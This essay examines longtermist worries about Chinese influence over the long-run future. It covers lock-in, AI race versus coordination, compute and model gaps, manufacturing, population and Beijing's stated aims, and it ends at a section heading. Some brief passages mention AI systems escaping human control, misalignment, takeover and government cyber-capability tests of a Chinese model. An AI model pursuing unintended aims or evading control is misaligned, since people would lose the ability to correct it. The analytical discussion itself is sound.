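# Chinese influence over the long-run future, and whether steering advanced technology can offset it

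## What is the concern about China and the long-run future?

Longtermism is the view that people alive today should give great weight to how their actions affect the world over centuries, millennia and longer. Most longtermist work has been about how humanity can survive, for example by avoiding nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. A smaller body of writing is about who will decide what kind of civilisation humanity becomes if it does survive. China comes up often in this writing. It is the main rival of the United States in advanced AI, and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs it without competitive national elections or independent courts. Some longtermists fear that this system of government will help shape technology and world order at a time when one generation's choices could bind many later ones.

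The concern is about the party-state, meaning the Chinese government as the CCP runs it, not the Chinese people or Chinese culture. Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage, is a liberal democracy. Writers on the subject often blur this distinction by speaking of "China's values". This does more harm over long periods than short ones, because a ruling party can fall or reform while the country continues.

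### The argument in steps

The argument rarely appears whole. Its proponents rely on four claims:

1. China will hold a large share of the world's technological power in the coming decades.
2. Some decisions that people make with such power this century will last for centuries or longer.
3. The party-state's values and institutions would make the lasting result worse than it would otherwise be.
4. People who care about the long-run future should therefore try to offset Chinese influence, and steering the development of technology is a promising way to do it.

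Technological power here mostly means AI. Its most advanced form would be superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts set a higher bar, requiring it to surpass humanity's combined intelligence. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a loose name for AI in general.) Progress depends heavily on compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI, which is why much of the policy debate is about who may buy which chips. Other technologies matter too. In *The Final Frontier* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, warns that if America gives up its lead in space, China's state-driven model could leave the world reliant on Chinese systems and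 standards for a long time.

The claim about durability is the least familiar of the four. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), which takes the far future to begin roughly a hundred years from now, gives the example that AI might lock in a totalitarian regime robust enough to last for an extremely long time. Many longtermists have doubted that anything short of extinction has predictable effects that last that long. The philosopher William MacAskill argued against them in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks several events with very persistent effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including the creation of institutions that artificial general intelligence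 (AGI, meaning AI able to do most human work) would enforce. *China Derangement Syndrome*, by Panickssery, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on why AI might matter here. He says that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be, while AI systems might have no such limits.

The claim about values is comparative, but people who make it do not always say what they are comparing. People on both sides agree that the CCP rejects limited government and controls business, speech, association and religion, including Panickssery, who thinks most American fear of China is overblown. These facts alone do not show that the future would be worse under the CCP's influence than under that of whoever would hold power instead. Showing that requires a description of the alternative, including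 what an American government would do with the same technology.

Concern about China justifies action only if some available measure would work and do more good than harm. The harm people raise most often is that a country hurrying to beat China has less time to find and correct misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. A longtermist could accept every claim about the party-state and still oppose a race for this reason.

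### Domination and the shared future

There are two different concerns about China's influence over the long-run future. One is that China comes to dominate the world. The other is that China holds a large share of the influence even if things go well and nobody dominates.

Domination would make China a hegemon, a power that no rival can resist. Amadori and colleagues describe the usual account of how a state gets there, which they call the "dominance doctrine". It begins with AI that can do AI research. Once AI systems improve AI without waiting for human researchers, any gap between the leader and the rest grows by itself. The leader then uses its better systems to design and build new weapons, until it can disable every rival's defences easily and at little risk, which is a decisive strategic advantage. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can keep its superintelligence under control,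 which people worried about misalignment deny.

A country might not need weapons to dominate the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, American or Chinese, probably could outgrow everyone else combined, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading. A country could also pull ahead by controlling the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so that country's economy would dwarf any confined to one planet. The danger is not specifically Chinese, since Forethought thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world, by extending their present restrictions on chip sales. Others doubt that AI converts into power so readily. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded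 in August that neither country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence (CNAS 2026).

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, depicts Chinese domination. China wins a war fought mostly by robots and drones, aligns its AI with CCP values, and takes 95% of the galaxies, but it lets other countries, including the United States, keep their land. This is very different from the conquest that many American politicians describe, and almost all of the loss is in the long-run future.

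The shared-future worry gets much less attention. One of the clearest statements of it is a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *China Derangement Syndrome*. The commenter imagines the main powers dividing outer space among themselves and expects the Chinese government's portion to be illiberal in the ways that China is now. In a particularly bad case, an AI-enabled surveillance state there would lock in something like current party ideology and prevent moral improvement. A reply called the point novel among the responses to the essay but disagreed with it, arguing that lock-in is overrated and that mass surveillance alone does not make a form of government permanent.

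Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why both governments might deliberately choose such a division. Suppose each holds 10 units of resources today and gives itself an even chance of winning a contest that leaves the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If a government values each tenfold increase in resources equally (logarithmic utility), it would value that gamble the same as a certain 100 units. An even split would give it 5,000. Both sides should therefore want the deal, provided they make it while they are still unsure who would win and someone can find a way to enforce it.

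One of the most hopeful current plans for AI also gives China a share of the future. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, describes the later stages in *Introducing Plan A*. Each country with AI would probably either give its systems its own values or leave that choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts. The supplementary material discusses what kind of auction should divide up the galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong reply, objects that whatever wealth people hold when AGI arrives would become a permanent claim on the cosmos. The reply is about rich and poor individuals, but the objection also applies to governments with little change.

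How bad a shared future would be depends partly on what others can do outside the Chinese portion. Forethought suggests that with even two systems, people could compare them, and the two could compete or engage in moral trade, a bargain in which parties with different values each give up what matters less to them. Domination by a single hegemon would be worse because people would have nowhere else to go. But a shared future may well be more likely, and avoiding war and AI takeover would not rule it out.

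### Keeping a lead, coordinating, and the doubt about both

Proposals for steering technology fall into two camps. One aims to keep ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) takes this position, calling it essential that the United States and its allies stay in front of authoritarian governments such as the CCP. The main tool is export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. But not everyone who wants an American lead wants those limits. David Sacks, while he was the Trump administration's AI czar, described winning as when "the world runs on the American technology stack", and on that view selling more chips abroad is part of winning.

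The other camp wants the two countries to coordinate. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each side can verify that the other is complying. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan's supporters want a transition that might otherwise take a single year to take perhaps a decade. In a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the plan's authors put the odds of this or something like it at only 5–20%.

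These two approaches conflict on the question of Chinese influence. One of Kokotajlo's four principles for a deal is to let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Alexander thinks Beijing might sign partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Coordination may protect better against misalignment and war but leave China with more influence over the future than it would otherwise have had.

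Both camps assume that someone can steer technology. Technological determinists think that physics and economic incentives fix its course, whatever governments choose. A milder doubt is whether governments can act in time. Clarke and Whittlestone describe the pacing problem, in which new technology changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it. They also describe the related Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape while it is young, but nobody can foresee its effects then. By the time the effects are clear, changing course is slow and expensive.

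Determinism, if true, would weaken the concern about lock-in as well as the case for action. The LessWrong reply that called lock-in overrated also suggested that forms of government follow military technology. On this account, mass democracy did well between the American Revolution and the Spanish Civil War because amateur riflemen mattered in battle and could threaten a state, and it has since lost ground to administrative rule. If that is right, the next shift in military technology could undo both the party-state's system and the American one, and there would be less reason to fear that either will last.

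### Who raises the concern, and who rejects it

Longtermist philosophers, AI companies and US officials all warn about Chinese power over AI, but their concerns differ. MacAskill is concerned with the whole future of civilisation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is talking about American primacy in his own time, and has said that the real threat to AI safety is any country but the United States setting the global standard. Companies raise both concerns, sometimes in the same paragraph.

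Critics have criticized the longtermists and the companies separately. The bluntest criticism of longtermists came in 2023, in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, published by the socialist magazine Jacobin. It claimed that public documents show longtermists were key players in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict semiconductor exports, which many commentators had attributed to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. Later reporting gives this claim some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, who once researched existential risk at Oxford, among the officials whose work led to the controls. It also traces funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy to two think tanks that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. This evidence shows that longtermist ideas about China have already affected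 policy, but not that the fear is mistaken.

Critics say companies profit from the story of a race with China, and the publication Transformer has collected examples. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress about Chinese military AI, received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic invokes China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips,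 does so to argue for looser ones.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so its article is partly a criticism of its own funder. If anything, that makes it more credible on this point. But a company can gain from a true claim, and the article is stronger on China. Beijing's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a serious state-led push for AGI would require. Several Chinese chief executives do say they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money than their American counterparts. Transformer worries that Washington may start a race to AGI by acting as if one were already under way.

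This criticism weakens the domination version of the concern much more than the shared-future version. A country that spreads ordinary AI through its factories and sells it abroad could gain a large influence over the long-run future without racing for superintelligence.

Other critics accept that the stakes are high but deny that America is the safer holder of the power. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, likens the company's certainty on the subject to religious dogma. The LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race* asks whether a Chinese lead would be much worse, and suggests that a party obsessed with keeping power has a strong motive to stop an AI it cannot control. One commenter there adds that American control of AGI would put whoever held office at the time in charge, not "democracy", and that presidents, like party leaders, reach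 the top by seeking power. Another warns against confusing a state with its current regime, since American regimes change often. That answer holds as long as elections can still remove a president who has AGI.

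## How much power will China have over advanced technology?

People who worry about China's long-run influence assume that China will hold a large share of the world's technological power. Estimates of that share vary widely depending on what people measure. China's best AI models are a few months behind America's, but its leading chip designer, Huawei, produces less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. Chinese factories install more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

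### AI models

Most of China's best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. The best American models are closed. Analysts therefore often treat the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, because on this measure the gap grows daily until the next release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

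A three-month gap is at the low end of recent estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For the first five months of 2026, it put open models four months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of China's strongest models, was about eight months behind. CAISI also presented the gap as widening, but The Decoder noted that independent measurements showed it was roughly constant and that the agency probably has a political agenda.

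China does worse in cybersecurity, which matters a good deal for power between states. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what such a gap can mean in practice. The two institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20.

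Some analysts express the gap between Chinese and American AI models as a percentage, which can make it look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the top models, citing Stanford's AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's October calculation, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. On another index a month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. The percentage depends mostly on how hard the test is, because strong models all score near the top of an easy one. Months are a better unit, but if AI progress speeds up, a country that stays six months behind falls further behind in what its systems can do.

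Analysts also disagree about where the gap is heading. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, judged in the summer that Kimi K3 had narrowed it from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could widen to nine months. Chinese developers are losing access to Nvidia chips rented in other Asian countries, and American companies are making it harder to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Many people in the industry think Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those companies deny it. If they do depend on it, the gap is small partly because of American openness, and American companies could widen it by releasing less. None of these estimates covers models that companies have yet to release.

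### Compute

The compute gap is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated output is 880,000, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and it reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty. An older estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations also came to 4% for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

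The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling would not close the gap. In an implausible case Epoch considered, where Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers can provide in 2028, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. At that point, Huawei would be limited more by its weaker chips than by memory, because Chinese foundries lack the machines to print transistors as densely as Taiwan's TSMC does for Nvidia.

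In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory production grows about eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch doubts that Chinese lithography machines able to close the density gap will arrive before the early 2030s, so its forecast is weak evidence about the decades after that.

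DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese vendors, including Huawei, to ship a total of 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026 and take about 13% of the world market. This is compatible with Epoch's much lower figure because DIGITIMES counts chips regardless of how powerful they are.

Chinese companies also buy foreign chips, so their computing power depends on more than China's own production. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, a share that had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China, and including it would raise China's share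 to perhaps 7 or 8%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers, even the US government cannot know how China uses the compute it gets.

Chinese companies can stay within months of the frontier on so little compute because followers can see what worked and skip the leader's failed experiments. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good AI workers and one has ten times the chips, it can have roughly ten times the workers. The gap in months doesn't measure this difference, which will matter more as AI does more of the work.

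### Electricity, factories and robots

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, disputes the view, held by many Americans, that this will win China the AI race. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity and that China generates less per person than America does. Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a lack of chips. Qian is writing about whether the United States could risk slowing AI development for a while. The argument is convincing over that period but weaker over 20 years, because by then China might have the chips, and its ability to build power stations quickly could let it use them sooner.

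Manufacturing is China's greatest strength. China accounts for roughly 30% of world manufacturing output, and in 2024 the UN Industrial Development Organization projected that its share of industrial production would reach 45% by 2030, with the United States at 11%. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, 54% of the world total, against about 34,000 in the United States. Chinese manufacturers supplied more than half of the robots installed in China, so the country depends less on foreign suppliers for robots than for advanced chips.

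But most of these machines repeat fixed movements, and robots that can do a person's job in an unfamiliar place barely exist. Robots succeed at 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin's account of the AI Index. China's lead in robots will give it much more power if AI becomes able to control them well, but that AI may be American.

### Research talent

China trains a great many AI researchers, but many of the best ones work in the United States. Qian cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Some prominent people have returned to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, now chief AI scientist at Tencent. But salaries at Chinese labs are about an eighth of those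 at American ones, and the shortage of compute means researchers can try out fewer ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that the AI Index puts China ahead on patents, publications and citations, and the United States ahead on notable models and private capital. Caixin puts American private investment at $285.9 billion and counts 50 leading American models to China's 30. These figures are consistent with China having plenty of able researchers but not enough hardware. An American immigration crackdown could send more talent to China within a few years. If AI takes over most research, though, the number of human researchers will matter much less in both countries.

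### Which inputs would matter most

How much chips, factories and people matter depends on how AI progress accelerates. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the fastest, which is the dominance doctrine's starting point, AI systems improve AI software. This requires no new hardware, because better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. A slower loop adds better chip designs, and the slowest also adds production, with AI and robots building more chip factories, power stations and robots.

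In the software loop, the initial stock of compute matters most. China's 5–8% share would limit how many AI researchers it could run and how many experiments they could do. Its electricity and factories would hardly matter if the loop ran its course in a year, because even China cannot build a chip industry that fast.

In the industrial loop, growth depends on how quickly an economy can reproduce its own productive equipment. China would start with the world's largest manufacturing base, the most industrial robots and twice as much electricity as America. It would also have years to use AI to address its weakness in chips. A country with better AI could erode this advantage by directing human workers more effectively and redesigning its factories, and America's allies, particularly Japan, South Korea and Germany, have large industries of their own. Even so, China would fare much better in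 a slow advance than in a fast one.

### Ding and the diffusion deficit

All of this concerns what a country can make. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the rivalry as less a test of who has the better AI model or the most compute, and increasingly a test of each country's governance and economic model. The most developed argument of this kind is in political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which argues that new technologies have changed the balance of power mainly through diffusion, their spread across the whole economy. The countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers adopted them widely, but had not always invented them or dominated the newest industries.

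Ding's cases cover three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, and American science was well behind Europe's. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. Ding credits this to a broad base of ordinary mechanical engineers more than to a brilliant elite. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses using computers more widely.

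Ding applied the idea to China in a 2023 article on the "diffusion deficit". On international indicators, China ranked far higher for producing innovations than for adopting them. Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, for example, even though consumers had quickly taken up mobile payments. The article compares China with the Soviet Union after the Second World War, whose scientific achievements led foreign observers to overrate its economy. Ding also counted the universities that could train competent AI engineers. The test was generous, requiring at least one researcher who had published at a leading venue. The United States had 159 such universities and China had 29.

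This evidence is several years old, and China's record since then is mixed. The robot figures suggest that manufacturers adopt some technologies very quickly. Beijing has also made diffusion its official goal, and its 2025 AI+ Initiative aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Qian warns against treating targets like these as achievements, and lists diffusion among the areas where Americans imagine a Chinese advantage without good evidence. Ding's general claim also rests on very few cases, because the leading power has rarely changed.

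A more basic objection is that AI may break the historical pattern. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, partly because owners had to rebuild them and workers had to learn new methods. If AI systems can do the work of engineers, a country can copy the skills that Ding found to be scarce, and AI can help with its own adoption. The leader might also go from useful AI to superintelligence in a year or two, before differences in how countries adopt technology had time to matter.

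Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change, however fast the laboratories move. Safety rules, liability and the need to learn from real-world use all slow it down. Their argument is most persuasive for hospitals and power grids, and much less so for AI research, where a few companies control the whole process and want to automate it as soon as they can.

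China would not lead on either side's view in this dispute. If Ding is right and China's diffusion deficit persists, China will get less from AI than we would expect from its inventions. If AI moves too fast for diffusion to matter, the country with the most compute, now the United States, will have the advantage. China does best in between, where AI becomes good enough to run factories and robots but improves slowly enough for China to build many of them.

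### Population and "peak China"

In its 2024 projections, the UN expects China's population to fall from 1.42 billion to 1.21 billion in 2054 and 633 million in 2100. It expects the US population to rise from about 345 million to 421 million by 2100. China's population would shrink from four times that of the United States to one and a half times, and from 17% of the world's population to about 6%. These are the UN's middle figures, which assume that Chinese fertility recovers slightly from its current level of about one child per woman. If it does not, the population will fall more steeply.

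Population is a main reason some scholars think Chinese power has peaked or soon will. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that an ageing workforce, debt and foreign resistance were ending China's rise, and that this made the next decade more dangerous because Beijing might act while it still could. In line with their argument, China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024, measured at market exchange rates. The economist Nicholas Lardy replied in *China Is Still Rising* (2024) that this relative decline mostly reflected American inflation and a strong dollar, and that China was still growing faster in real terms. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is already larger than America's.

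Long-range forecasts of China's economy differ mainly over productivity. In 2022 Goldman Sachs projected that China would overtake the United States around 2035 and have an economy of $57 trillion in 2075, against $51.5 trillion for the United States and slightly more for India. Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng of Australia's Lowy Institute expected Chinese growth to average only 2–3% a year to 2050. They thought China might still become the largest economy but would never gain a meaningful lead. Even in the more optimistic Goldman Sachs forecast, the three economies are similar in size in 2075, with none of them dominant.

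All these projections assume that people do most of the work. In a standard growth model, a 1% fall in the number of workers lowers output by about 0.6%, because labour earns about 60% of income. If AI and robots can replace workers, that effect shrinks towards zero, and output comes to depend on chips, machines and energy. The UN expects China to lose only about 14% of its people by 2054, with most of the decline coming later. If AI does most work by the middle of the century, China will have completed the transition before the worst of its population decline. An ageing country with many robots might also find automation easier to accept, because it would have fewer young workers to displace.

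Population could still matter for politics. Governments may negotiate over resources that nobody yet owns, such as those in space. If they divided these resources by population, China would get almost three times as much with today's population as with the one projected for 2100, so the party-state would have a reason to settle early.

### A range for China's share

The measures above give some limits on China's share of world power, though no single number can fully describe it. If AI advances quickly through software, compute is the best guide, and China's share at the start would be around 5–10%. If AI advances slowly through industry, manufacturing is a better guide, and 25–35% is plausible. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, China's share will probably stay near its present 17–19% of the world economy for some decades and then decline gradually as its population falls.

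A reasonable overall range for China's share is therefore about 5–35%, with 10–25% more likely than either extreme. This range is a judgement, and it covers only futures in which no hegemon emerges. A fast software advance makes a hegemon more likely, and an American one could reduce China's share to almost nothing. Chinese domination would probably require a long industrial advance, a breakthrough in chipmaking, or both a stolen copy of a leading American model and enough compute to use it. Even at the bottom of the range, China would probably be the second most powerful state in AI.

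## What does China's government want, and how does its influence spread abroad?

The importance of China's share of technological power will depend on how its government uses that power. Some specialists think Beijing is carrying out a long-term plan to replace the United States as the world's leading power. Others think it mainly wants to keep the Communist Party in power and hold the territory it claims.

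### A long plan or limited aims?

The fullest case that China has a grand strategy is *The long game* (2021), by the political scientist Rush Doshi, who later helped run China policy in the Biden White House. As evidence of a grand strategy, Doshi looks for ideas in authoritative texts, institutions able to carry them out, and behaviour that matches. He takes the texts from a database he built of Communist Party documents, including memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials.

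Doshi finds three phases in China's strategy, each beginning when Beijing changed its view of American power. After the Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, the party came to see the United States as its main adversary and set out to quietly weaken American power over China. It put off buying aircraft carriers and spent the money on mines, submarines and missiles that could keep the US Navy away. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began building its own order in Asia, with carriers, overseas bases, the Belt and Road infrastructure programme and a new development bank. Since Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016, Doshi thinks, the aim has been to displace the United States globally by 2049, partly by leading in technologies such as AI. In the order he expects, China would dominate Asia and have "partial hegemony" in much of the developing world, which might gradually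 spread to industrial countries, but this would fall well short of ruling the world.

The international relations scholars Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Does China Want?*, after tracing a few key phrases through 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. They concluded that China is a status quo power whose aims are limited and mostly regional, and that nearly all of those aims date to the nineteenth century or earlier.

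*What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a version for the magazine Foreign Affairs, reports that the slogan "the East is rising and the West is declining", which worries many people in Washington, had appeared in only 32 articles in the party's main newspaper. It also reports that 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers showed no wish for China to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone. It points to China's behaviour as well. China gave up more than 500 square kilometres to North Korea in the 1960s, signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000, and makes no claim to almost four million square kilometres that the Qing dynasty once ruled.

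A government planning to dominate the world would probably deny it, which weakens this evidence. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the paper, replies that Beijing teaches these peaceful claims to its own schoolchildren, which makes them harder to contradict later. That is true up to a point, but the party also taught class struggle for decades and then welcomed private business. One reader of the post objected that past empires usually talked about protecting trade or resisting someone else's imperialism, so Chinese speeches would look much the same whether or not Beijing wanted hegemony.

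Other scholars criticised the counting itself in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026), a set of letters to the journal that published the paper. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall pointed out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name misses much of the hostility. The letters also argue that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it takes more risks to pursue them as it grows stronger.

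Doshi's method is less vulnerable to concealment, because it examines what China does as well as what its leaders say. But much of that behaviour could also be defensive. A government afraid of the US Navy would buy mines and submarines whether or not it wanted to lead the world. And if we read modest statements as part of a strategy of biding time, it is hard to see what Beijing could say that would count against the theory.

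A middle position fits the evidence better than either. Scobell and He (2026) argue that Beijing has no comprehensive plan for world domination and is driven by fear that the United States wants to break up China and end party rule. They think it feels secure in the short term and worries more about the future. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss holds a similar view. Kuo (2025), in a podcast episode also called *What Does China Want?*, summarises her view as being that China wants to make the world more accommodating to its own autocracy but isn't deliberately exporting autocracy.

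These theories make different predictions about what China will do as American power declines. On Doshi's account, Beijing should become more ambitious when it thinks the United States is weakening. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, reports that many Chinese experts do think so, seeing America's military advantages narrowing and its alliances fraying. Yet Da Wei, a scholar at Tsinghua University whom Kuo quotes, says that China has neither the capability nor much desire to fill the gap that Trump has left in world leadership. China's behavior over the next few years should test these theories better than another count of speeches would.

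Defensive aims are only partly reassuring about the long-run future. A party that wants to survive indefinitely might accept a deal that guaranteed its survival, which a government bent on domination would not. But it may also try to influence any country, technology or institution that could one day threaten it, and there could be very many of these. It is also hard to infer from modest claims on land what Beijing would want from outer space or advanced AI, where there are no old borders to restore.

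### What Beijing says it wants

Xi launched the Global Governance Initiative in September 2025. It has five principles: sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, putting people first and practical results. Kang and his co-authors see it as a plan to preserve the system based on the United Nations, with a larger role for China. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025*, published before the launch, is more suspicious of China's talk of reform. It describes Beijing as putting party principles into international institutions' documents and its own officials into their leadership, while blocking serious attempts to reform the UN Security Council. These two accounts are compatible. The UN system gives China a veto, and a strong emphasis on sovereignty protects the party from criticism of how it governs, so Beijing can sincerely want both to keep the system and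 to make it less liberal.

In July 2025 China's government published a 13-point action plan for global AI governance. In it, the government asks countries to build computing and clean power infrastructure, share open-source technology, write common standards through existing international bodies, and help developing countries catch up. It also supports a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN forum where governments can discuss the technology.

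A year later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should follow four principles. They should share AI openly, keep it under human control, protect the diversity of civilisations, and govern AI together, with an important role for the UN. Xi also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, an apparent reference to American export controls. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, AI application centres run with six regional and international groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

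The principle about civilisations is the most relevant to the long-run future. Xi wants "humanity's common values" to shape AI, but he also wants AI to leave each country's culture intact. That would probably let every government decide which values its AI systems have. The world he describes has many sovereign systems, some very illiberal, rather than a single Chinese one. This is much closer to the shared future than to domination, but a country's stated preference for equality is less credible once that country is ahead.

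### Superintelligence or wide use?

None of Xi's four principles mentions superintelligence. He compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, calls for it to be a trusted tool, and talks mostly about using it in industry. The AI+ Initiative similarly sets adoption targets and doesn't mention AGI. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), from a Thai newspaper, reports that roughly 80% or more of businesses in major Chinese industries already use AI. That figure is an undefined "adoption rate", and a company could presumably count as an adopter after buying a few chatbot subscriptions, so it is better evidence of what officials want to measure than of how much China has changed.

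Some evidence points the other way, besides Chinese chief executives' statements that they are pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the party's Politburo told officials to take seriously a technology whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and translators still disagree about which the Politburo meant. The government could also be concentrating compute in secret, but Chinese AI companies would notice the resulting shortage.

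It therefore seems likely, perhaps 85%, that Beijing is not racing for superintelligence in the way many Americans fear. This could change quickly if its leaders believed that an American superintelligence was close and would threaten party rule. For now, Chinese influence is more likely to spread through ordinary technology that other countries buy, download or agree to use.

### Technical standards

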